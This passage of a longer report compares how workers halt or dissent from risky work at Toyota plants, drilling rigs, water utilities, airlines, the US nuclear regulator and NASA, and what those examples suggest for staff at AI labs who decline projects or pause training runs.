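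A manager's leave seems to have had more influence than another colleague's, raising coworkers' take-up by 23 points rather than 9. Dahl and colleagues expected this because a boss can reveal more about the consequences of taking leave. It would also be awkward for a manager to hold leave against his staff after taking it himself. But the evidence is fairly thin. The researchers had no data on who was a manager, so they counted the two highest earners in each workplace as managers, and a gap this large would appear by chance alone about 8% of the time.

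Beauregard reports in *Corporate work life balance initiatives* that managers and professionals were more likely to use flexible-work policies if they worked with powerful supervisors and colleagues who could protect them from the career damage they expected.

The influence also passed from one father to the next. By the fourth father in a workplace, more than half of the first father's effect came through the fathers in between. Six years after the reform, the first fathers' influence accounted for about a fifth of the rise in take-up among their coworkers. The influence spread slowly at first, partly because most fathers began their leave nine to eleven months after the birth, and colleagues could then see how the employer treated them when they returned.

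The fathers' fears seem to have been exaggerated. The reform had no statistically significant effect on their later earnings, and the estimated loss was under 2%. That estimate seems to be an average over all eligible fathers, so the loss for those who took leave because of the reform could have been about three times as large. Taking four weeks of leave with legal job protection also strains relations with an employer much less than refusing to work on its largest contract.

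Colleagues can also learn from bad outcomes. OpenAI's dismissed researchers believe they lost their jobs for raising concerns. If the first person to use a permission at a lab loses her job, her colleagues could learn not to use it.

### Testing this on refusals and pauses

A lab or university could adapt the consulting experiment cheaply. Real managers would read about an engineer who declined a project or halted a run, then choose someone for a desirable assignment. The experiment would randomly vary the engineer's reason: a security risk to the company, a moral objection, too much other work, or no reason. Choosing between candidates would be more informative than another rating out of 7, because only one person can get the assignment.

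The effect of senior staff's example is harder to test. A lab could randomly pick half of the team leads who had once declined a project or stopped a run, ask them to tell their teams about it, and count how many people on each team did the same over the next two years. A vice president's example might not reassure a new hire, who could reasonably think that only vice presidents get away with it. Hearing that the vice president had approved a junior colleague's refusal and then given her a good project would be more useful.

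Using flexible hours can affect an employee's reputation only if other people find out. In the American company, managers and employees agreed about whether the employee used flexible hours in only 64% of cases, so much of the flexibility probably went unnoticed. An engineer who quietly arranges to avoid a project may protect her reputation in the same way. But her colleagues then learn nothing about how the lab treats people who refuse, so the next person to refuse has to do so without knowing how risky it is.

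Norway's reform also suggests that a lab could change its rules to make pausing routine. It could schedule a stop in every long training run and restart only after several people had each privately confirmed that it was safe. Their colleagues wouldn't need to know who had hesitated. The lab could try this on some runs and compare the number of problems found with the number in other runs. People might soon start confirming without checking, however. Idle computers are also expensive, so a lab has more reason to avoid unnecessary pauses than Norway had to avoid giving leave to fathers who didn't badly need it.

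Measuring the effect on careers would take much more data. Suppose 50 people at a lab decline a project in a year, and 20% of similar colleagues are promoted. If declining does no harm, about ten of the 50 should be promoted. If it cuts their chances by a quarter, the expected number is seven or eight, but chance typically moves the total by about three in either direction. The lab could easily miss a serious penalty or see one that isn't there. It would need several years of records, or pooled records from several labs.

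## Stopping work on assembly lines, oil rigs and flight decks

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules don't give individual staff the power to halt work, but car makers, drilling companies and airlines have for decades told people to stop when in doubt. How often people use that power varies widely. Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky signal a problem thousands of times a week, while airline crews break off only about 3% of the landings that company rules require them to abandon.

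### What happens when a Toyota worker pulls the cord

Workers on a Toyota assembly line pull an *andon cord*, or on some lines press a button, when they find a defect, run short of parts or need help for any other reason. At one plant in Japan, Toyota expects people to pull the cord even if they only suspect a problem, according to Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012).

The company's own description, which Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes, goes roughly like this:

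1. The worker pulls the cord. A lamp lights up, and a signboard shows which workstation needs help.
2. The line keeps moving towards its next *fixed position*, the point at which each station has finished one complete job.
3. The supervisor or team leader hurries to the station and helps to fix the problem.
4. If they fix it in time, the line never stops. Otherwise it stops at the fixed position.

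Lean Blog (2026), citing a handbook by Liker and Meier, says the line may run for another 5 to 30 seconds after a worker pulls the andon cord. A team leader can deal with many small problems in that time, so most pulls don't stop the line. A reader's comment on Toyota UK Magazine quoted the Kentucky plant's website, which described the andon as "more of an alert system".

The delay also makes the stops less disruptive. Workers at all the stations have just finished a job when the line reaches the fixed position, whereas an immediate stop would catch those at other stations halfway through one. The person who pulls also only has to decide that she wants help, not that the problem is bad enough to stop a factory. The line stops by itself if the help isn't enough.

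All this depends on someone being free to respond when a worker calls for help. In Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), former Toyota manager Harada explains that team leaders should be available to respond instead of constantly making parts. Toyota is therefore paying for people who may look underused when there are few calls. Harada says they should use that time to investigate the causes of earlier calls.

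### Two thousand pulls a week in Kentucky, two in Michigan

Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* (2026) cites a 2008 BBC report that workers at Georgetown pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week. Gemba Academy, a training company, gives a much higher figure from the plant's virtual tour, about 5,000 pulls a day. The plant was then building 2,000 vehicles a day. At that rate, Gemba Academy's figure would mean two or three pulls per vehicle, and the BBC's about one for every five vehicles. The two sources may count different kinds of pull, or the number may have changed over the years.

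Even at the lower figure, pulling the cord is ordinary. Committed workers do it all the time, so a manager can't infer much about someone's commitment from it, as in the signalling example at the start of the report. *Come to Work, But Don't Pull the Cord* (Bodek, 2013) reports that Gary Convis, who ran the Georgetown plant, told visitors he expected only two things of his workers: "Come to work, and pull the cord".

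At a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, workers pulled the cord about twice a week, roughly a thousandth as often as workers at Toyota. It seems unlikely that a new factory had that many fewer problems than Toyota. An article quoted by Lean Blog (2007) blames "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. Workers rarely pulled the cord even though Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened and had trained team leaders who were free to answer calls.

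Toyota had more success in changing an American plant at NUMMI, its joint venture with General Motors in Fremont, California. GM had closed the plant in 1982 after years of absenteeism and labour disputes. When it reopened in 1984, many of the same workers came back, now with an andon cord. In *How to Change a Culture*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, John Shook, who worked for Toyota on the project, calls the cord the best example of how the culture changed. He recalls GM colleagues asking whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line, and Toyota answering that they would have an obligation to stop it.

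Shook's theory is that people change how they act before they change how they think. If so, a worker who pulls the cord and gets help learns more from that than from any speech about trust. But the cord was introduced along with many other changes, including a union contract that promised to avoid layoffs. A worker who doesn't expect to lose her job has less reason to fear stopping the line, so the cord alone can't explain how workers changed.

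Other American manufacturers still put production first. Lean Blog reports that workers are still told to "keep the line running". In July 2024 the chief executive of Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Ram vehicles, told analysts that too many of its American-built vehicles needed rework. The defects had to be fixed either way, and fixing them during a pause on the line would often have been cheaper.

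### The case against the cord

Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, two labour writers, studied NUMMI and similar plants for their 1988 book *Choosing Sides*, and called the system "management by stress". In their account, managers assume that a line where nobody pulls the cord has slack, so they speed it up or take workers away until the lights start coming on again. The cord helps workers with the day's problems, but managers also use it to find out how much more work people can bear.

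They also describe peer pressure. Teams had few spare staff, so colleagues had to do an absent member's work and resented that person for it. A cord can create similar pressure, since the board shows everyone which station has a problem and a stopped line affects people who have kept up.

Parker and Slaughter wrote to warn trade unionists about the system, but their description of how managers interpret a line that doesn't stop is plausible. According to Gemba Academy, Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, thought that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. A manager who suspects hidden defects will look for them, but one who believes the line is extremely good may well conclude that it could run faster.

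Frequent use of the cord therefore doesn't prove that pulling it never hurts a worker's standing. Someone who pulls it far more than her colleagues might get a reputation for being slow, even at a plant where everyone pulls it sometimes. The pull counts from Kentucky and Dearborn can't show whether this happens unless they are matched with the same workers' ratings and promotions, and no such comparison seems to be public.

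### Stop-work authority on paper

Drilling, construction and gas companies usually grant stop-work authority through a written policy, and they often require workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work. In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) point out that the pledge can hurt the workers it is supposed to protect, because it turns permission to stop into an obligation. After an accident, the employer can blame a worker for carrying on despite having promised to stop unsafe work.

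*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. It found that stopping work depended on more than an individual's willingness. Workers worried about how others would respond, whether anyone would believe them, and whether their jobs were secure. They also disagreed about what counted as dangerous. A written policy helped some of them because they could point to it as the reason for stopping. Support from managers and teammates could also help.

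The quotation in the title suggests another obstacle. If a crew stops, the customer still needs the gas, and somebody will have to come back and do the job. If a policy covers only the moment of stopping, the worker has to guess what happens next.

Training people to be more assertive doesn't seem to solve this. Havinga and colleagues describe aviation courses that made trainees more willing to challenge their superiors in exercises. But these courses were part of wider programmes, known as crew resource management, which have not been shown to make flying safer.

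### Crews who stop without calling it stopping

Havinga and colleagues instead watched people work. Over three months, one of the researchers studied a water utility and rode along with six of the crews that repair its burst pipes and leaks. The ten operators he accompanied faced traffic, heavy machinery, sewage and sometimes asbestos.

Crews stopped work at least once on more than half of the days observed. Operators working alone handed over at least part of the work on almost half of the jobs. Two-person crews with an excavator also gave up a fair number of jobs before starting them. The operator told the scheduling office what the job needed, and the office sent another crew.

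Operators handed jobs over because a bigger crew or different tools would make the work easier, because their shift would end too soon to finish, or because they would have had to cut off many people's water around dinner time. Hardly any of them thought of this as a safety decision. New operators learned when to hand a job over as part of learning the trade.

They didn't have to justify these decisions either. Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because they were tired, and said that people had listened to these colleagues and nobody had punished them. One operator said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things".

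In other cases, crews changed how they did the work. One crew using older equipment to look for a blockage was considering a step that could have damaged the pipes around a house. A crew with newer equipment could have avoided that step. The operators discussed handing over the job, then adjusted their plan to reduce the risk and carried on. This may have been the best decision available, although a manager counting stops would see it as a failure to use stop-work authority.

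Written procedures had little effect. All but one crew said that at least one checklist they had filled in that day included an item they considered impossible. Some ticked the item, some crossed it and some left it blank, but they all did the work in much the same way. They saw no point in stopping, because the next crew would face the same item.

The researcher saw only one job stop because of a requirement on a checklist. An operator found that a leak was inside a railway corridor, where the rules required an observer to watch for trains. He called his supervisor and the scheduling office, who could arrange for an observer. He hadn't opened the checklist, but he knew the rule, and this time stopping would make the work safer for the next crew.

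These results are encouraging, but Havinga and colleagues counted almost any unfinished job as a stop, including one that a crew handed over at the end of a shift, which is very different from refusing a supervisor's order. The study also covered only six crews, in an organisation that already seemed to trust them. When a job was urgent and no other crew was free, the crews usually kept going. Crews at a remote depot were more reluctant to stop because they tended to hear which colleagues had to finish the job.

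An AI lab could copy the handover more easily than the andon cord. If an engineer who declines a task knows that another team will pick it up, it is less likely to seem like her responsibility alone. This helps only if the other team can do the task more safely or doesn't share her objection. If she thinks nobody should do it, a handover gives the task to someone else without resolving her objection.

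### What the Deepwater Horizon crew said before the explosion

On 20 April 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded. Eleven people died and 17 were injured, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Transocean owned the rig and leased it to BP.

Five weeks earlier, Transocean had paid for a review of the crew's attitudes to safety. Lloyd's Register, which assesses industrial risks, sent two inspectors to the rig from 12 to 16 March. They held focus groups and individual interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to a summary of The New York Times' reporting by the law firm Parker Waichman. Lloyd's Register told Energy Voice that Transocean had commissioned the reviews to understand its own safety culture and check its equipment.

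News stories often reduce the results to "half the crew feared reprisals". The published wordings are more complicated:

- *From a Transocean Survey* (2010), an excerpt from the Times article, puts it at "only about half" of those interviewed who "felt they could report actions leading to a potentially 'risky' situation without reprisal".
- In the same excerpt, the inspectors write that "this fear was seen to be driven by decisions made in Houston", where Transocean had offices, rather than by leaders on the rig.
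- Eblin Group's *Fear Kills* quotes the inspectors as finding that "almost everyone felt they could raise safety concerns" and expected action, if the rig itself could deal with them.
- Safety News Alert's *Report on BP spill* gives the version from the presidential commission on the disaster, in which 46% of the crew "felt some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations".

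The 46% were describing their colleagues. If one worker on a crew of 50 were known to fear reprisals, the other 49 could all truthfully say that some of the workforce did. The share who were afraid for themselves could therefore have been much lower than 46%, though the Times' wording suggests it was substantial.

Much of the fear was about reporting mistakes, such as damaging equipment or dropping something from a height. One worker wrote that he was "petrified" of dropping anything because he might be fired. Barriers kept people out of the area, so he wasn't afraid of hurting anyone. This fear is different from being afraid to stop someone else's dangerous job, and a worker might readily halt a crane but not report that he had just dropped a spanner.

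The inspectors' distinction between the rig and Houston matters more for stop-work authority. Workers seem to have trusted the people beside them to fix a local problem. But *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010) reports that they also complained about unreliable equipment, which they blamed on putting drilling ahead of maintenance. A rig manager can replace a frayed rope, but the company and its client decide whether to take the rig out of service for repairs. An engineer at an AI lab may likewise trust her manager and still fear what a vice president will think.

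The survey's March interviews can't establish whether fear contributed to the blowout. Before the explosion, the crew had misread a pressure test and concluded that the well was sealed. People who think a well is safe won't stop work on it, however free they feel to do so. Still, fear might have kept someone from voicing a doubt about the test.

Transocean had similar trouble in the North Sea, where Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspected four of its rigs in 2009. The regulator praised the company's training and communication but criticised a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. According to Mason (2010), in *Transocean denies staff bullied over safety fears in North Sea*, Transocean's UK managing director, Paul King, told MPs that the regulator's report contained "positives and negatives" and that the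 company had found no widespread evidence of the problem.

### Breaking off a landing

In a *go-around*, pilots abandon a landing, climb away and usually try again. Airlines require one when an approach is *unstable* below a set height, often 1,000 feet. An approach is unstable if, for example, the plane is too fast, is sinking too quickly or doesn't yet have its wheels and flaps in position. Many airlines also have no-blame policies, under which they promise not to punish crews for going around.

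Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, written for the Flight Safety Foundation, that about 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews break off only about 3% of those. At the 4% rate, 100,000 approaches would include about 4,000 unstable ones, and crews would break off about 120 and continue the other 3,880.

Nearly all of the 3,880 would land without an accident, which is one reason the habit persists. Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, but this is probably too high. They apply an 83% success rate to all accidents during approach and landing, although in one place they say the figure comes from a study of planes leaving the runway. Runway departures make up only about a third of accidents, so on that basis the estimate would be about 27%. Going around also has risks, and crews reported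 that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially dangerous outcome.

To find out why crews continue, the researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent unstable approach. About half had experienced both a go-around and a landing from an unstable approach in the previous five years. The researchers randomly told each of these pilots which kind to recall. Their average answers, on a scale from 1 to 6, were:

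| Statement | Went around | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| I expected the company to support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| We made the right decision | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| The company supported our decision | 5.17 | 2.18 |
| The company criticised our decision | 1.48 | 2.22 |

Fear of the company explains very little of why pilots continue unstable approaches. Pilots who continued expected almost as much support for a go-around as pilots who went around. Only 4% of them said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 45% said it reprimanded pilots for unstable approaches.

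The difference in how dangerous the approach had seemed was much bigger. Pilots who continued were more likely to have been flying in good visibility. They said their own experience had influenced them most, followed by their crew's competence and coordination. Pressure from colleagues mattered somewhat, and direct pressure from the company hardly at all. Many also thought their airline's criteria for going around were unrealistic.

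Some of this could be hindsight, since a pilot who continued and landed safely has reason to remember the approach as manageable. The random assignment determined only which event pilots recalled, so it can't show that a lower sense of danger made them continue. But the pilots who continued weren't simply defending themselves, because on average they slightly agreed that they should have decided differently.

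Rank and silence also affected whether pilots went around. Fewer than half of the pilots who continued had discussed a go-around. Pilots who continued were also more likely to feel that the cockpit's authority structure inhibited them from calling for one. Among those who went around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who continued. A junior pilot who speaks up can evidently make a difference, but has to tell the captain during the landing that it is going badly.

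Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend automatic warnings, so that the junior pilot would not have to make that judgment aloud. They also want airlines to set targets and follow up each unstable landing without punishing the crew. The researchers surveyed 128 managers, and more than a third did not agree that they debriefed every crew that broke the rules. Managers who gave a figure for how often their own company's crews complied guessed 34% on average, about ten times the industry's rate.

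A couple of airlines told the researchers that their crews go around almost every time they should. If that is accurate, the way pilots think doesn't make the 3% figure unavoidable. The researchers don't explain what those airlines do differently.

### How the settings compare

| Setting | How often people stop | How long it lasts | Who responds | Must they justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota in Kentucky | From 2,000 pulls a week to 5,000 a day, most of which don't stop the line | Often seconds | A team leader | They explain the problem, but even a suspicion is enough |
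| Water repair crews | On more than half of the days observed | Until another crew can take over | The scheduling office and the next crew | No |
| Drilling rigs | No public count | Until someone has reviewed the job | Supervisors, and sometimes the client | They usually have to explain the danger |
| Airliners | About 3% of unstable approaches | Usually several minutes | The crew itself, with air traffic control | No-blame policies rule out punishment, but an airline may ask for a report |

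People seem to stop most readily when doing so brings help. A Toyota worker gets a team leader within seconds, and a water crew can leave the job to people with better tools. But pilots who abandon a landing have to try it again with less fuel, and their passengers may miss connections. This compares only a few very different jobs, so something else could explain the pattern, such as how dangerous the problems look.

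The frequencies also measure different things. Flight recorders log a plane's speed and height, so airlines can count the times a crew should have gone around and didn't. Nobody has an equivalent record of the defects that Ford's workers noticed and let pass. To find out whether its staff stop too rarely, a lab would need a similar record, perhaps a log of each time a model crossed a warning threshold, whether or not anyone reacted.

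Almost all of these figures measure how often workers used their authority to stop work, while the Transocean survey measured fear. Only two of the studies offer evidence of what happened to people afterwards. Pilots reported both support and criticism, and water operators said nobody had punished colleagues who stopped because they were tired. Both studies rely on what workers said, and neither tracked anyone's pay or promotions.

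The pilots' good experiences may not carry over to AI labs. Many airlines promote pilots to captain in order of seniority, so a manager who resented a go-around would have few ways to punish the pilot for it. A lab manager who resents a halted training run can give the next good project to someone else.

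## Formal dissent at the US nuclear regulator and NASA

An engineer who doubts a safety analysis usually has to persuade someone senior to look at it again. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has two formal procedures for raising such doubts. NASA created its own after losing a second shuttle crew.

These channels let staff escalate a disagreement but don't permit them to refuse work. An NRC engineer whose dissent is rejected still has to do the work that follows from the decision she opposed.

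### Two ways to disagree at the NRC

*Non-concurrence* is for documents that are still in draft, such as an inspection report. NRC (2014) opened it to employees who had a role in writing or reviewing the document. It works roughly like this:

1. The reviewer raises her disagreement with her supervisor and tries to settle it informally.
2. If that fails, she withholds her approval and explains why on a form.
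3. Managers answer in writing, and whoever signs the document makes the decision.
4. If she still disagrees once the document is out, she can use the second procedure.

Non-concurrence is hard to do discreetly. Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin’ at the NRC*, describes a draft inspection report that ten people had to approve, with each name and date in a block on the document, so a refusal would have stood out.

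A *differing professional opinion* (DPO) challenges a position the agency has already adopted. Employees and contractors can both file one, normally after trying informal discussion. NRC (2023) set these targets for handling it:

| Step | Who acts | Business days |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the issue qualifies | The programme's manager | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | The filer and the decision maker | 10 |
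| Appoint a panel | The programme's manager and others, including the filer | 10 |
| Review the issue and write a report | The panel | 75 |
| Decide | Usually the head of the office responsible | 30 |
| File an appeal | The filer, if she is an employee | 15 |
| Decide the appeal | The agency's top staff official, or the commissioners | 77 |

If every step takes as long as the targets allow, the process lasts 227 business days, or about 45 working weeks. Managers can get extensions. Filing doesn't automatically suspend the disputed decision, although managers are supposed to act on anything that looks like an immediate danger.

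The panel normally has three members, including one from a list the filer may provide. Neither her supervisor nor her supervisor's supervisor can chair it, and it has to ignore her qualifications and possible motives. This is a good rule, since managers are bad at guessing motives, such as why people use flexible hours. The panel also examines whether she is right, which OpenAI's compliance review mostly leaves to the decision makers. But the panel's advice isn't binding, and the person who decides usually runs the office that took the position she disputes.

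Filers can work on their dissent during office hours. The NRC doesn't accept anonymous differing professional opinions (DPOs), but someone who doesn't want to be named can ask a manager to file for her. When the case closes, a dissenter can ask the NRC to make the file public, with or without her name, and managers decide what to release. The agency keeps the file for 30 years.

Few NRC employees file a DPO. NRC (2014) counted 28 in about ten years, at an agency where almost 3,000 people answered the 2012 staff survey. An engineer who files one may be the only person in her office who ever has, whereas Toyota workers pull the cord every day.

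### What happened to people who used them

In 2013 the NRC surveyed staff who had filed non-concurrences. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gives the results:

- 75% said they had received poor performance ratings afterwards
- 63% felt excluded from work activities
- 25% thought they had missed promotions
- 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them
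- 32% said their views had been fully considered before the decision.

These figures look dreadful, but the article doesn't give the number of respondents. The first four percentages could come from as few as eight people, but the 32% couldn't, because two out of eight is 25% and three is 38%. One possible explanation is that only people who reported some harm answered the questions about what kind. The 75% would then be a share of those people, and the share of all users who got a poor rating would be lower.

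The NRC later ran a second survey, covering cases that closed between 2014 and 2016. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains an internal study of reprisal, in which the agency blacked out the numbers from both surveys because so few people had taken part. The legible text indicates that a smaller share of non-concurrence users reported damaged ratings in the second survey than in the first. But fewer of them replied to the second survey, and the study warns against generalising from either.

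The agency's inspector general, who works independently of its managers, could check the ratings directly. For the *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), the inspector general's auditors followed up claims that staff had received lower ratings for filing. They confirmed that several filers' ratings had fallen in the next rating period, but could not show that filing was the cause. To get closer to an answer, they would have needed to know how often the ratings of similar staff fell in the same period.

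People who filed DPOs seemed much happier. The NRC surveyed the 12 who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, eight felt fairly treated, and six had received an award. Anyone who had left the agency, perhaps because of how colleagues had treated them, had no chance to answer.

The 2018 study also reports that some DPO filers in the same period believed the agency had reassigned them, excluded them from work or lowered their ratings. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) calculates from an unredacted copy of the page that nine people had answered, so these were probably the same nine. Each person therefore accounts for 11 percentage points. In the later DPO survey, every result was either 0% or 100%, and Lochbaum acknowledges that they could all have come from a single person.

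The NRC doesn't appear to have published the share of users who would file again. That figure would have been useful, because someone can lose a promotion and still think the dissent was worth it.

### What other staff expect

The surveys of the whole workforce are far larger. The inspector general's office received 2,981 responses in 2012, and Lochbaum puts the usual response rate at nearly 80%. These are the results for 2012 and 2015:

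| Staff who | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Would be willing to use the formal routes | 69% | About 62% |
| Would be unwilling | 15% | About 15% |
| Expected using them to harm a career | 18% | About a third |
| Didn't know whether it would | 46% | About half |
| Thought people could take the truth up the chain without fear | 61% | 64% |

The comparison is rough because some of the 2012 questions covered only DPOs. But the reputation of the formal routes seems to have worsened, even though staff felt about as free to speak as before. By 2015, only around one in six thought using them was harmless. Of those unwilling to use them, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

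In the 2015 survey, 20% of staff had heard of someone in the past year who had met a negative reaction after expressing a differing view. But the relevant offices had records of only about five reports of reprisal in three years. Both figures could be accurate, because hundreds of people can hear the same story, and someone who has just been punished for one complaint may not want to file another.

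Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, compares the agency with the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The NRC had kept Davis-Besse shut until spring 2004, partly because of the plant's poor safety culture. In a survey at the plant, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, close to the 69% of NRC staff who were willing to use the formal routes in 2012. The questions were different, and filing a formal dissent is a bigger step than telling a manager about a problem. But Lochbaum is right that the NRC had treated similar numbers as a serious warning at a company it regulated.

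### The agency's reply and its reforms

An NRC spokesman answered the 2014 criticism by pointing out that the head of the agency's risk analysis division had filed a non-concurrence that January and still had his job. This is weak evidence against the criticism. The division head was senior, and in experiments senior objectors get a milder reaction than junior ones. In addition, the survey respondents complained about ratings and exclusion, which can affect people who keep their jobs.

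Solorio (2014), who ran the branch responsible for the process, responded more fully in *Improving NRC's Internal Processes*. He called the negative feedback the most useful part of the assessment and promised better training, clearer expectations for supervisors, and more information about good and bad experiences with non-concurrence. *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a post on the blog Nuke Power Talk, defends the process as one of the agency's strengths because it makes sure minority views get considered. That may well be true, but a process that improves the agency's decisions can still be bad for the people who use it.

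By November 2014 the inspector general's office was satisfied that the NRC had dealt with all eight of the office's recommendations (Dingbaum, 2014, *Status of Recommendations*). Yet the 2018 study found that nobody kept a central count of reprisal complaints and that the NRC had no procedure designed for investigating them. A complaint could go to the managers it was about.

In 2019 the NRC was considering how staff should report retaliation for raising safety concerns, and it later adopted a policy. Under the 2023 directive, managers must make sure appraisals don't reflect badly on anyone for using a DPO. The inspector general's office also agrees to make reasonable efforts to supply the number of reprisal allegations it receives and substantiates. These figures should eventually show whether formal complaints are rising, but they won't count staff who never complain.

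### The Diablo Canyon dissent

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than part of its original design standard allowed. Peck thought the plant's licence required its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, to prove that the safety equipment would still work, and that the reactors should shut down until the company did so.

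Peck first filed non-concurrences, which did not change the agency's position. In July 2013, after he had left the plant, he filed a DPO. A panel reviewed it, and in May 2014 the head of the office responsible for reactors rejected it. The agency held that an earlier study of a stronger earthquake on another fault already covered the danger. Peck appealed. In August the Associated Press revealed the dissent. In September the NRC's top staff official turned down the appeal, and the agency released the documents. The reactors kept running throughout the dispute.

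Peck got a review of his technical argument, written reasons and a second decision from someone more senior. OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise their staff anything as thorough in their published policies. But the process took about 14 months from filing to final answer, so if Peck had been right about the danger, the plant would have run for more than a year without the proof he wanted.

By then Peck had moved from Diablo Canyon to teach at the NRC's training centre in Tennessee. The move alone isn't evidence of punishment, because the agency limits how long inspectors stay at one plant. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* claims that the NRC repeatedly investigated him, never found wrongdoing, and left him facing significant barriers to his career. If that is accurate, he kept his job, but dissenting seriously harmed his career. His performance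 ratings and the reasons for the investigations would help to check this claim, but neither seems to be public.

### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he warned his managers in a memo that the rubber seals in the boosters' joints could fail and kill a crew. On the evening of 27 January 1986, freezing weather was forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning. He and other engineers told NASA by teleconference that cold made the seals less reliable, and Thiokol recommended waiting for warmer weather.

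NASA officials challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' support. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly gave the presidential commission on the disaster his memo and other documents. He said afterwards that Thiokol kept him on the payroll but cut him off from NASA and from the real work of redesigning the joint. That summer he went on sick leave, diagnosed with post-traumatic stress, and never returned. Many families in his part of Utah depended on Thiokol, and some colleagues and neighbours shunned him. A lawsuit against the company failed. He later investigated accidents as a forensic engineer and lectured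 on engineering ethics, and in 1988 he won a major award for scientific responsibility.

The penalties he described came after he testified, so they are weak evidence of how Thiokol would have treated him if the launch had gone well. He would probably have kept his job, but he might have become known as the engineer who had tried to stop a successful launch. An objector whose warning doesn't come true can lose credibility even if the risk was real.

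Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the launch recommendation. After he testified, the company took away much of his responsibility. Edward Markey, then a congressman, proposed barring Thiokol from future NASA contracts if it punished its engineers for speaking. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of the redesign, and he stayed until he retired in 2001. Markey's threat worked partly because Thiokol had one essential customer, and that customer answered to Congress. (As a senator, he was also the one who publicised the NRC survey in 2014.)

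### Columbia and the right to go higher

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. NASA engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit and tried three times to get them, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

Rodney Rocha, an engineer who had asked for images, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He also reminded readers of NASA's posters telling staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He showed the draft to a colleague but didn't send it to the managers. He later explained that he was too low in the organisation to challenge the head of the mission management team.

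The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that organisational barriers had "stifled professional differences of opinion". It also found that managers had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. The engineers could hardly do this without the images they were asking for. A safety researcher at an AI lab could face the same problem if she has to show that a run is dangerous before anyone will pause it, but needs the pause to find out whether it is.

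NASA then gave senior engineers and safety officials, known as *technical authorities*, their own chain of command and funding outside the projects they oversee. It also wrote a dissent procedure into its project rules. A team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask for a higher review. If she asks for a review, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take the document to the next level of management. If she still disagrees with the outcome, she can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

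Writing the document together is a good idea because it makes the two sides find out exactly what they disagree about and lets the engineer put her argument to the manager above them in her own words. This process would have given Rocha a recognised way to appeal above the mission managers, though he would still have needed the courage to use it.

The best-known test of NASA's dissent process came in 2006, before the launch of the shuttle Discovery. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, put on record that they opposed the launch because foam might again come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. O'Connor stayed in his post for another five years, and Scolese became NASA's associate administrator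 in 2007.

Public disagreement with the head of the agency didn't end either man's career. But they were among the most senior people at NASA, and giving an opinion on the launch was their job. NASA doesn't appear to have published figures on how often junior engineers file dissents, or what happens to those who do.

### What AI labs don't have

Permanent civil servants at the NRC and NASA have much better protection against dismissal than most AI researchers. The government generally needs a reason to dismiss them, and they can appeal to an outside board. But NRC staff still reported receiving poor ratings and being excluded, so a lab that promised never to dismiss an objector would solve only part of the problem.

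Nuclear engineers also have a written standard to argue from. Peck could point to the plant's licence, which the owner could not change on its own, whereas Anthropic unilaterally weakened its commitment to pause training. A dispute that leaves a 30-year file is also easier to reconstruct than one conducted over Signal in messages that have disappeared.

Inspectors general can compare a complaint with personnel records and publish what they find. METR's team at Anthropic has no such task.

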